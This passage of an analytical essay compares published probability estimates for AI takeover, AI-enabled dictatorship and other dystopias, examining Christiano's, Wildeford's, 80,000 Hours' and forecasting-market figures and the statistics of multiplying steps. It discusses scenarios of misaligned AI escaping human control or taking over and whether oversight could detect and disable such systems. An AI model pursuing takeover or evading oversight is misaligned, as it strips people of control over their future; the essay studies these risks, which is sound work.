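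Shah seems right that a change of goals isn't enough, since the new goals would also have to favour releasing people. But even a small chance of release can add up over time. If the system had a 1 percent chance of freeing people in each century, the chance that it would free them within 10,000 years would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Fodor was also right that Ord should have shown more of his reasoning, but Fodor's doubts about the technology have held up less well. He argued that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had worked only in simplified settings with a clear measure of success, such as computer games. By March 2023, Shah could point to ChatGPT as a counterexample.

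### Christiano's 46 percent

Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, published his estimates in 2023 because people often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He answered several versions of the question separately, because a future can be bad without extinction, and people might survive AI itself but die soon afterwards from something it had accelerated.

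Christiano's broadest figure is a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This is the sum of 22 percent for an AI takeover, 9 percent for mass death without a takeover, and 15 percent for other irreversible damage. He estimates an 11 percent chance that most people die because of a takeover, which leaves the other 11 points of the 22 percent for takeovers that most people survive.

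| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano's examples for the 15 percent are "driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments". Like Ord, he groups dystopia with other outcomes and doesn't give it a separate number. The chance of dystopia could be anywhere from close to zero to 26 percent, where the upper figure assumes that every takeover people survive is dystopian, and so is everything in the 15 percent.

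The categories are imprecise. The 22 percent includes 7 percent for a takeover by AI systems that earlier AI systems build "some day further down the line", which might be after the ten years. The 9 percent first refers to the death of most people, but in the sum it refers to extinction. If a tenth of humanity survived a war, hundreds of millions of people might be able to rebuild, in which case the damage would not be irreversible.

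Christiano warns readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure. He might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, without having learned anything new. One way to apply this is to round every figure to 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent, whichever is proportionally closest. The takeover risk then becomes 30 percent, while the 9 and the 15 both become 10, so the figures don't support the conclusion that Christiano thinks other irreversible damage is clearly more likely than mass death. He adds that only his guess of a 15 percent chance that AI built by humans takes over is closely related to his job, and he advises against deferring even to that.

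Christiano's total of 46 percent and Ord's of 1 in 6 differ partly because Christiano assumes that powerful AI exists. His 22 percent for takeover is close to Ord's 1 in 5 for catastrophe if AGI arrives. Christiano and Ord differ more in the rows where a dystopia made by people would belong. Christiano gives 15 percent there, within a decade, while Ord's "other" and "unforeseen" rows total about 5 percent over a century.

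### Wildeford's world in 2100

Also in 2023, the forecaster Peter Wildeford published a breakdown that does separate a dictatorship from other disasters. Its figures describe the world at the end of 2100 and add up to 100 percent.

| The world at the end of 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like today, with ordinary technological and social change | 73% |
| A rogue AI controls the world, and people survive | 9% |
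| Good for humans, but a moral disaster for others, such as digital minds or farmed animals | 6% |
| A really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship that someone created by misusing AI controls the world | 4% |
| Extinction caused by a rogue AI | 1% |
| Extinction from any other cause | 2% |

Wildeford gives extinction only a 3 percent chance, so almost all of the danger in this forecast is in futures that people survive. The dictatorship gets 4 percent, although Wildeford doesn't say how much of that would be permanent. Adding the rogue AI brings the total for dystopia to 13 percent. Adding the moral disaster brings it to 19 percent, but only if a future that is good for humans can count as a dystopia because other beings suffer in it. There is a reasonable case for counting it if digital minds are conscious and make up most of the population.

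One reader asked why people would still be alive under a rogue AI, and suggested that it might share some human values or need decades to kill everyone. The 9 percent combines these possibilities, even though they would be very different for the people involved.

Wildeford looks far more optimistic than Christiano, mainly because he gives a 73 percent chance that AI causes no dramatic break with the past. If that outcome is excluded, extinction, dictatorship and rogue AI make up 59 percent of what remains (16 of 27 points), which is higher than Christiano's 46 percent. The comparison is rough, since a nuclear war could cause extinction without powerful AI. Wildeford himself doubts how seriously anyone should take a forecast that looks more than 75 years ahead.

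### The survey of AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 published answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 and a mean of 34. The middle half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent. Nine people answered 70 percent or more, which pulled the mean above the median.

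These people were not a random sample of experts. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, a field that people who think the danger is small rarely enter. The published figures also include only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic estimated that the guests' circles represent perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. The organisers accepted that the event selects for concern about existential risk, but defended the survey as a fair picture of a group with widely varying views.

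The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and respondents interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10 percent and permanent disempowerment much higher, but said disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another excluded futures in which human preferences still had a major influence. The 25 percent therefore includes some futures that the respondents might consider good.

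Separate questions about extinction and dystopia would help, but the sum of their median answers might not equal the median total. Suppose three people give extinction 5, 20 and 10 percent, and dystopia 30, 5 and 10 percent. Both medians are 10 percent, which sum to 20, but the three people's totals are 35, 25 and 20 percent, with a median of 25.

The respondents seem worried about tyranny. When the organisers asked where people working on existential risk should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to take over, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On average they wanted slightly less for preventing takeovers by misaligned AI. But the question was about which work is neglected, so the answers don't show which danger they consider more likely.

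### Moving the comfortable takeover

The columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, criticises reducing such forecasts to one "probability of doom". He quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction, while Ord's 1 in 6 includes dystopia and Christiano's 46 percent includes takeovers that people survive, so listing all three as P(doom) compares different events.

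Even when an event is fully described, how it is classified can change the chance of dystopia severalfold. Suppose, for illustration, that in every takeover that most people survive, the AI systems keep them healthy, housed and entertained, and that 5 of Christiano's 15 percentage points for other irreversible damage are permanent dystopia.

| Estimate | Dystopia, if comfortable takeovers count | Dystopia, if they don't |
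|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 16% | 5% |
| Wildeford | 13% | 4% |

Reclassifying comfortable takeovers changes the ratio of benign futures to dystopias, but not the underlying forecast. If the remaining 54 percent of Christiano's futures go well, a benign future is about 3.4 times as likely as dystopia when comfortable takeovers count as dystopian (54/16), and 13 times as likely when they count as benign (65/5). The 46 percent stays the same either way, because humanity permanently loses control of its future even in a comfortable takeover.

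### What it means to lose potential

Whether a comfortable takeover counts as an existential catastrophe for Ord depends on what humanity's "potential" is. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) considers possible meanings of the word and uses dictatorships to test them.

Humanity's potential can't be the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing, and that will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The dictatorship makes a terrible future overwhelmingly likely, but on this definition humanity has lost nothing, because the best possible future is as good as ever.

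Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted in the best possible way. Greaves rejects this definition too. Many dictatorships are dangerous precisely because people would not act in the best way, and a definition that assumes they will leaves out that danger.

She concludes that "potential" should mean expected value, so an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, measured against immediate, painless extinction. She suggests that 90 percent or 50 percent could reasonably count as "a large fraction".

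The choice can decide whether a dictatorship counts at all. Let a free future be worth 100 and life under the dictatorship 0, and suppose the future had an expected value of 80 before the takeover. If people have a chance *q* of restoring freedom, the expected value afterwards is 100*q*, and the fraction lost is

(80 − 100*q*) / 80

This is more than 90 percent only if *q* is below 8 percent, and more than half only if *q* is below 40 percent.

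Wildeford puts the chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship at 4 percent. If people had a 30 percent chance of eventually overthrowing it, the takeover would, by this calculation, destroy 62.5 percent of the expected value. The same beliefs about the world give three probabilities of existential catastrophe from such a dictatorship, depending on the definition. The probability is 4 percent with the 50 percent threshold, zero with the 90 percent threshold, and 2.8 percent (0.04 × 0.7) if only dictatorships that turn out to be permanent count.

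Greaves also imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and reasonably expects to win. If they later learned the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, but the discovery would not have caused the catastrophe, which happened at the takeover. Greaves therefore prefers to judge an event by what it would bring about, not by what it would reveal.

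### How to make such estimates better

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards. Of these, 45 percent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They rate individual judgements like Ord's and Christiano's as low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. Simple surveys do somewhat better on rigour because individual errors may cancel out, but not if the respondents share biases or have influenced each other.

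In such a small field, the influence of earlier estimates on later ones is a serious problem. Aird compiled a *Database of existential risk estimates* in 2020 partly because he kept seeing the same informal survey from 2008, which had only 13 participants. He thought it had affected major decisions, including his own choice of career, and expected people to rely on Ord's figures in the same way. If later estimates resemble Ord's, it may be because the estimators had read him. Aird therefore offers a blank spreadsheet and encourages people to fill it in before looking at anyone else's answers.

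He still considers the estimates better than words like "plausible", and Beard and colleagues agree that expert opinion has proved useful in many sciences. They object mainly to how carelessly people use it here. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty more accurately, but few estimators report doing any. Estimators can also say how much each piece of evidence changed their minds, so others can disagree with one step without rejecting the whole number.

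They also recommend dividing the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimating each one. For dystopia, this would mean separate estimates for a human dictatorship, an AI takeover that leaves people miserable, and one that leaves them comfortable. Readers could then add up the estimates for the outcomes they consider dystopian.

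## The 80,000 Hours calculation that multiplies three steps

An estimator can divide a disaster into different kinds, as Beard and colleagues recommend, or divide a single route to it into steps. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses steps to estimate the risk of total rule by one regime that lasts for millennia or forever. The calculation covers roughly the next century.

| Step | Chance, if the steps above it have happened |
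|---|---|
| Feasibility: technology, particularly AI, makes it possible to entrench a regime | 25% |
| Attempt: a leader or group tries to use the technology for this | 25% |
| Success: they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule | 5% |
| All three | about 0.3% |

The exact product is 0.3125 percent, or 1 in 320. 80,000 Hours calls the calculation rough, says it is very uncertain about every input, and invites readers to substitute their own.

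### How the figure has changed

An older version of the profile, also called *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, gave no number but called the risk much lower than Caplan's 5 percent, reasoning that most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual. The comparison was unfair, since Caplan's tyranny only has to last a thousand years.

Stephen Clare rewrote the profile in 2024. His first version multiplied 10, 3 and 1 percent to get about 1 in 30,000. In *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), the August newsletter in which 80,000 Hours announced this version, he put the chance at "much less than 1%". By October, when 80,000 Hours posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had revised the article in response to feedback. The chance of success was now 5 percent, and the total had risen about a hundredfold in a few months. The total rose partly because the question became broader. The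 first version required either that a totalitarian state get the decisive technology first or that the first state to get it become totalitarian, while the revised version allows any leader or group to try.

80,000 Hours still gave the 0.3 percent estimate in September 2025, although its priorities had changed. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) put AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list, and its *Extreme power concentration* now gives the subject its highest priority but no overall probability. The newer profile covers more than totalitarianism, since a handful of people might make every important decision and still let everyone else live in comfort and speak freely.

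### Whether AI could preserve a regime

Dictators have often tried to avoid dying. Several Chinese emperors experimented with immortality elixirs, some of them probably toxic, and Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead put an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network and order it to keep pursuing his goals after his death.

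Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed this claim among the weakest parts of his case and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later wrote such a report, *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

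Digital error correction makes such long periods plausible, because it can copy an AI's goals more accurately than any human institution can copy its founders' intentions. Suppose a regime keeps 11 copies of its AI's goals, each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and the regime repairs any copy that differs from the majority. The goals are lost only if at least six copies become corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 2 billion in any given year, and about 0.04 percent over a million years.

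This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a hacker or a disloyal engineer might change all of them at once. Even when error correction preserves an instruction, the system still has to interpret it. An AI system told to defend the revolution would have to decide what that requires in circumstances the dictator never imagined. If a system's goals aren't stored separately from the rest of its thinking, they may also shift as it learns. A regime could restart an old copy now and then to check on its successors, but it would still be choosing between a system that learns and one that stays the same.

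Even with these doubts, 25 percent looks low for a whole century. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same researchers put the date for automating every occupation at 2116, so the wording of the question matters a lot. If such AI has a 90 percent chance of arriving within the century and makes entrenchment possible in two thirds of cases, feasibility is 60 percent and the total rises to 0.75 percent.

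### Whether someone would try

Many people in history have wanted to rule as much of the world as possible for as long as possible. According to 80,000 Hours, about a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s, and the Mongols once ruled about 30 percent. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half of today's countries as autocracies.

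The 25 percent estimate for an attempt depends on how many people ever get the opportunity. If three people do, and they decide independently, the estimate implies that each has about a 9 percent chance of trying (1 − 0.91³ ≈ 0.25). If 20 do, it implies about 1.4 percent each, which seems too low for a group likely to include several dictators. One person's opportunity might also make others more likely to try. 80,000 Hours warns that people who believe their rivals are about to seize power may try to do it first.

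The chances of an attempt and of its success are hard to estimate separately, because people are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. If only someone with an overwhelming lead would try, attempts will be rare but will often succeed. If the technology is cheap and widespread, many people may try and nearly all of them fail. An estimate that combines the low chance of an attempt from the first case with the low chance of success from the second will be too low.

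### What success would require

Totalitarian regimes have not lasted much longer than a human lifetime. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve, and the Communist Party ruled Russia for about 74. North Korea's ruling family has been in power since 1948. Like Caplan, 80,000 Hours attributes the end of the other regimes to foreign enemies and the succession of new leaders, but it adds resistance at home as a third cause.

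This record gives a sense of how much AI would have to lower a totalitarian regime's yearly risk of ending. If such regimes last 40 years on average, each has about a 2.5 percent chance of ending in any year, and practically none would last a thousand years. To have a 5 percent chance of lasting that long, a regime would need to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.3 percent, an eighth of the historical rate. To have the same chance of lasting ten thousand years, it would need to reduce the risk to about an eightieth of the historical rate.

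If enemies, resistance and succession contribute equally to a regime's risk of collapse, and AI eliminates two of them, the regime still has only about a 0.02 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. But the same AI systems could weaken all three, by winning wars, replacing soldiers who might mutiny, and outliving the ruler. Past regimes may therefore be of little use for predicting how long this one would last, because they depended on people.

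80,000 Hours chose 5 percent partly because it expects other countries to resist. Althaus disputes this in *David Althaus's Shortform*, where he responds to the first version's estimate of 1 in 30,000. He points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. Autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the world's GDP, so a coalition of them might keep its share of the future. Althaus thinks there could be a more than 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the universe and causes vast suffering indefinitely.

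His estimate is for a different event, because such a regime needs only part of the future. But the profile itself has the same gap. 80,000 Hours says that a totalitarian ruler entrenched in one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, and that this ruler could buy, copy or steal the technology after others had invented it. Yet the calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a ruler who only wants to keep one country might not need. Read literally, the calculation leaves out the route that 80,000 Hours thinks may be the most likely.

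### False alarms and blind spots

A regime that wants to last also has to find its opponents before they organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI can't do this without serious mistakes. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold flags many loyal people, who may then turn against the government, while a high one lets real opponents escape. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

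Because opponents are rare, false alarms are very common. The top row below uses an example from Anastasopoulos and Lian, where "99 percent accurate" means the system correctly classifies 99 percent of opponents and 99 percent of loyal people. The other rows change the assumptions.

| People scanned | Opponents among them | Accuracy | Opponents caught | Loyal people flagged | Share of flagged people who are opponents |
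|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 citizens | 10 | 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 citizens | 10 | 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 senior officials | 100 | 99% | 99 | 9 | 92% |

Better accuracy changes this arithmetic a great deal, as the middle row shows, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change it. They give stronger reasons to doubt that regimes will reach such accuracy. People adapt by using code words, leaving their phones at home or wearing masks, so a system trained on last year's behaviour misses what they do this year. Officials also adjust the data to please their superiors, and frightened citizens pretend to be loyal.

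China's pandemic controls illustrate the problem. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. People protested against the restrictions in several cities that November, and in December the government abruptly dropped many of them. In Iran, cameras that used AI to detect women without headscarves did not stop women from going out uncovered or prevent a nationwide uprising in January 2026.

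Both governments survived, however. China detained some of the protesters, and Iran used live ammunition and foreign militias, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people. These cases show that surveillance doesn't prevent unrest, but not that it can't help a regime last. Iran's rulers needed men who were willing to shoot. If they had autonomous weapons, they wouldn't need those men, and the backlash from false alarms would matter much less to them.

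The dilemma is also mildest inside the ruling party, where Caplan thinks totalitarianism was most vulnerable. A party's leadership is a small group of known people, among whom disloyalty may be fairly common. In the bottom row of the table, more than nine in ten flagged officials are disloyal. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better on known individuals than on a whole population. Their argument therefore gives more reason to think perfect policing is unlikely than to think a lasting regime is unlikely.

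### Comparison with Caplan's estimate

Caplan's 5 percent looks 16 times higher than 0.3 percent, but it covers ten times as long. At a constant rate, 5 percent per thousand years is about 0.51 percent per century, because

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.0051

In the other direction, 0.3125 percent per century adds up to about 3.1 percent over a thousand years. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 1.6, a tiny difference for guesses of this kind.

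Their agreement means less than it seems to, because they describe different events.

| | Caplan | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| When the regime must arise | Within a thousand years | Within about a century |
| How much it must rule | The world | All or a substantial part of the world |
| How long it must last | At least a thousand years | Many millennia, or forever |

A world tyranny that lasted 1,500 years would count for Caplan but probably not for 80,000 Hours, while a permanent tyranny over half the world would count only for 80,000 Hours. Caplan mainly fears that tyranny would come from a peaceful union of countries, whereas the 80,000 Hours calculation requires someone to gain a decisive advantage over their rivals.

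A constant rate is also a poor assumption for AI. If the danger comes mainly from a period when one group might get far ahead, a free world that gets through that period may be much safer afterwards. The 0.3 percent would then be close to the total risk for all time, rather than a tenth of a larger total.

### How errors multiply

Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result. Doubling all three gives 50, 50 and 10 percent, which multiply to 2.5 percent, eight times the original result. Halving them gives 0.04 percent. Someone could reasonably hold either set of numbers, so the calculation alone can't show whether the risk is 1 in 40 or about 1 in 2,600.

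The inputs may also rise and fall together. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the safer one, AI progresses slowly and power stays widely shared. In the more dangerous one, AI progresses quickly and a few people control it.

| | Feasibility | Attempt | Success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer world | 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Dangerous world | 45% | 40% | 9% | 1.62% |
| Average of the two | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.81% |

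The averages match the inputs in the original calculation, and multiplying them gives 0.31 percent. But the true risk is the average of the two products, about 0.81 percent, which is 2.6 times as high.

It is a mistake to use average values for attempt and success after assuming that entrenchment is feasible, because feasibility is evidence about which world we are in. Entrenchment is nine times as likely to be feasible in the dangerous world, so if it is feasible, there is a 90 percent chance that the world is dangerous. The chance of an attempt is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10, or 37 percent. If someone does try, the world is almost certainly dangerous, and the chance of success is about 8.8 percent. Multiplying 25, 37 and 8.8 percent gives the correct answer of 0.81 percent.

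Links between the steps can also lower the risk. Suppose feasibility is still 25 percent. In one world the technology spreads widely, so attempts are common (45 percent) but rarely succeed (1 percent). In the other, attempts are rare (5 percent) but succeed more often (9 percent). The averages are the same again, but the true risk is only 0.11 percent. The original figure could be too high or too low, depending on how the steps are connected, and 80,000 Hours gives only a single value for each step.

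### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics distrust multi-step estimates in general because almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough steps. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him roughly even odds at each, which comes to 1 in 64. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is clearly much stronger than expected and should get better than even odds at the sixth.

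People who commit the fallacy fail to update as each step happens, as in the example of the two worlds. They also hesitate to call any step nearly certain and forget that the same outcome could happen another way. Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* multiplies six steps to reach about 5 percent. A commenter on the report suspected that this fallacy explained much of their disagreement with Carlsmith, who later raised his estimate to about 10 percent.

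Multiplying the steps is correct if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. It also lets people see which steps they disagree about, which a single guess doesn't. 80,000 Hours uses only three steps and describes its 5 percent as the chance of success assuming that entrenchment is possible and someone tries, so the number of steps isn't a serious problem here. A better objection is that the calculation leaves out some routes to dystopia. For example, a democracy could drift into tyranny without anyone planning at the start to entrench a regime.

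Estimators can check for the fallacy by asking people for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest about AI forecasts, reports a survey of 42 people who gave both kinds of estimate for a catastrophe caused by an AI system that escapes human control. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gave a probability of 18.7 percent, while their direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent.

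Multiplying the steps gave lower totals than the respondents' direct answers, as the critics would expect, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. A correction of that size would raise 0.31 percent to about 0.4 percent. This comparison isn't a very strict check, because the respondents may have adjusted their direct answers to fit the steps they had just estimated, and they were considering AI takeover rather than a human tyrant.

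### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the question. They ask what could save humanity from extremely powerful AI and treat destruction as what remains if every protection fails. They consider four protections:

- a technical plateau, where scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful;
- a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research;
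- alignment, where AI systems become that powerful but their goals keep them from destroying humanity;
- oversight, where people reliably detect and disable systems that would.

Each protection is needed only if the earlier ones have failed, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. The table shows how much the result varies between imaginary people with different opinions.

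| Estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues find the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least about 5 percent. Someone who thinks the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of preventing dangerous AI must also think alignment and oversight together have at least a 75 percent chance of succeeding to keep the risk at or below 5 percent (0.2 × 0.25). That is demanding because each protection has to last for thousands of years. For example, a ban would require rival countries to give up the benefits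 of advanced AI indefinitely, and oversight would have to become more reliable as AI systems became more powerful.

These totals estimate the probability that humanity is "destroyed", not the probability of dystopia. "Destroyed" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, which would be a dystopia on most views. It excludes takeovers in which AI systems hold political control but leave people largely free in their private lives. It might also exclude rule by a human dictator whose AI obeys him, because the AI hasn't destroyed humanity. In that case, the risk of stable totalitarianism would mostly be additional to these figures.

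Leaving out a route to tyranny makes the 80,000 Hours estimate too low, whereas leaving out a route to survival makes the estimate by Cappelen and colleagues too high. To allow for such omissions, they suggest adding an entry for other survival stories. They acknowledge that their approach shifts the burden of proof to the optimists, much as Nordmann complained that Bostrom did. This shift provides no evidence, but it can expose overconfidence. For example, many people would accept a 5 percent chance that a dictator with advanced AI succeeds, but fewer might say they are 95 percent sure someone would stop him, even though both statements express the same belief.

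The risk here also depends on whether the protections tend to fail together. Carelessness, for example, might cause all of them to fail. Suppose that each protection has a 90 percent chance of working in one world and a 10 percent chance in another, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Each protection then works half the time on average, like the moderate optimist's, but the risk is about 33 percent instead of 6 percent.

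### Why the spread matters

Someone who is unsure about each step should also be unsure about the total. To measure that uncertainty, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting risks are below 3 percent, and about 5 percent are 50 percent or more. A single very low answer makes the product small, however high the other answers are.

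The essay's headline estimate is 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of these results, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. The probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary average, which can be much higher. If two worlds are equally likely, and the risk is 0.1 percent in one and 40 percent in the other, the geometric mean is 2 percent, but the chance of catastrophe is about 20 percent. Because the method draws the steps independently, the ordinary average of its results must be close to the original 18.7 percent. The essay accepts that the ordinary average stays near the usual estimates, but argues that people should look at the whole distribution instead.

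That advice is sound, and it applies to stable totalitarianism. If each input in the 80,000 Hours calculation were equally likely to be half as large or one and a half times as large, independently of the others, there would be eight equally likely combinations. The average risk would still be 0.31 percent, but the risk would be below 0.12 percent in half of the combinations and about 1.05 percent in one, which would account for 42 percent of the total risk.

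Finding out which combination is closest to the truth could therefore be more useful than refining the average. For AI takeover, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* finds that the most informative question is whether people could contain a misbehaving system before it gained control over nearly everyone. For tyranny, the most informative question may be whether a ruler could replace soldiers and officials with AI that nobody else can check, because that ability would make entrenchment feasible, tempt people to try it, and help them succeed.

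## Five AI futures priced on Metaculus and Manifold

80,000 Hours estimated the chance of one kind of dystopia. Users of the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold have instead assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible futures for AI, so readers can directly compare the chance of a dystopia with the chances of better outcomes. The five futures come from *Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak.

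| World | How far AI goes | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress soon runs out of steam | AI has limited effects, good and bad |
| Futurama | AI causes a revolution on the scale of the industrial one | Most people benefit |
| AI-Dystopia | The same as in Futurama | A tiny elite benefits and most people are worse off |
| Singularia | AI improves itself and becomes something like a new species | AI systems act as "benevolent gods" and provide abundance |
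| Paperclipalypse | The same as in Singularia | AI systems cause human extinction |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia make the same technical assumptions but differ in who benefits. In both worlds, AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, and it remains a tool. In Futurama, people use it to reduce poverty and widen access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use it for surveillance, many people lose their jobs, and existing inequalities become entrenched. Ordinary people also lose the ability to refuse or subvert orders, the same loss that makes possible the coups that Forethought describes.

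Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities. They also wrote that some people might call a future Futurama and others might call it AI-Dystopia. People already disagree like this about the present, in which billions have escaped poverty but the world is still very unequal.

### What the forecasters said

Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into a single forecast. Manifold is a prediction market where people use play money, called mana, to buy and sell shares that pay out if a particular outcome happens. If a share that pays 100 mana costs 9, traders as a group are treating the outcome as about 9 percent likely.

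Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) had 245 forecasters by November 2025 and resolves at the start of 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* had 77 traders in December 2025 and resolves in 2150.

| World | Metaculus, November 2025 | Manifold, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 30.6% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.4% | 9% |
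| Singularia | 19% | 38% |
| AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together | 26% | 17% |

Suppose that AI matters a great deal and civilisation recognisably continues, which leaves only Futurama and AI-Dystopia. The conditional probability of dystopia is then

24.4 / (30.6 + 24.4) ≈ 44 percent

on Metaculus, and 9 / (36 + 9), or 20 percent, on Manifold. The Metaculus forecasters considered a good outcome only slightly more likely than a bad one, while the Manifold traders considered it four times as likely.

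Singularia, as Aaronson and Barak describe it, is also a benign future. Together, Singularia and Futurama are about twice as likely as AI-Dystopia on Metaculus and about eight times as likely on Manifold. AI-Fizzle might also be benign, but it is harder to classify. One Manifold user asked whether it would include a world war that stopped AI research.

Metaculus forecasters and Manifold traders differ mainly over who will benefit from AI. They gave Futurama and AI-Dystopia similar combined probabilities, 55 percent on Metaculus and 45 percent on Manifold. If the traders had divided their 45 percent in the same proportions as the forecasters, they would have given AI-Dystopia 20 percent. So about 4 of the 15 points between the two estimates of AI-Dystopia come from Manifold's smaller total, and the other 11 from how the traders divided it.

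### Different dates

Both conditional probabilities could be right, because they describe worlds a century apart. If 55 percent of the AI-Dystopias that existed in 2050 reformed into Futuramas by 2150, and no new dystopias formed, the AI-Dystopia share would fall from 44 percent to 20 percent. Each dystopia would need only about a 0.8 percent chance of reforming per year, well below the historical rate of about 2.5 percent for totalitarian regimes.

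It would also mean that most AI-Dystopias weren't hard enough to reverse to count as technological dystopias. Aaronson and Barak's description doesn't require an AI-Dystopia to last.

But the different dates probably don't explain much of the gap. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* covers the same five worlds and also resolves in 2150, yet its prices have sometimes implied a much higher chance of dystopia than Metaculus.

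| Traders so far | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Dystopia, given Futurama or AI-Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% | 63% |
| 51 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% | 29% |
| 55 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% | 32% |
| 69 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 20% |

The probability of AI-Dystopia fell from 31 to 9 percent while only seven new traders joined. The probability of AI-Fizzle then fell from 20 percent to less than 1 percent, with only four more traders joining. News about AI might justify some of this movement, but it's hard to think of news that would justify all of it.

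### Thin trading and the people who take part

A few people can move these prices because so little is at stake. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 mana. Total trading in the first market was about 9,900 mana, and one visible purchase was for 2,000. In the second, total trading was only about 5,800 mana when the market had 69 traders. According to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of markets, the second market was still open in June 2026 and had only 117 traders.

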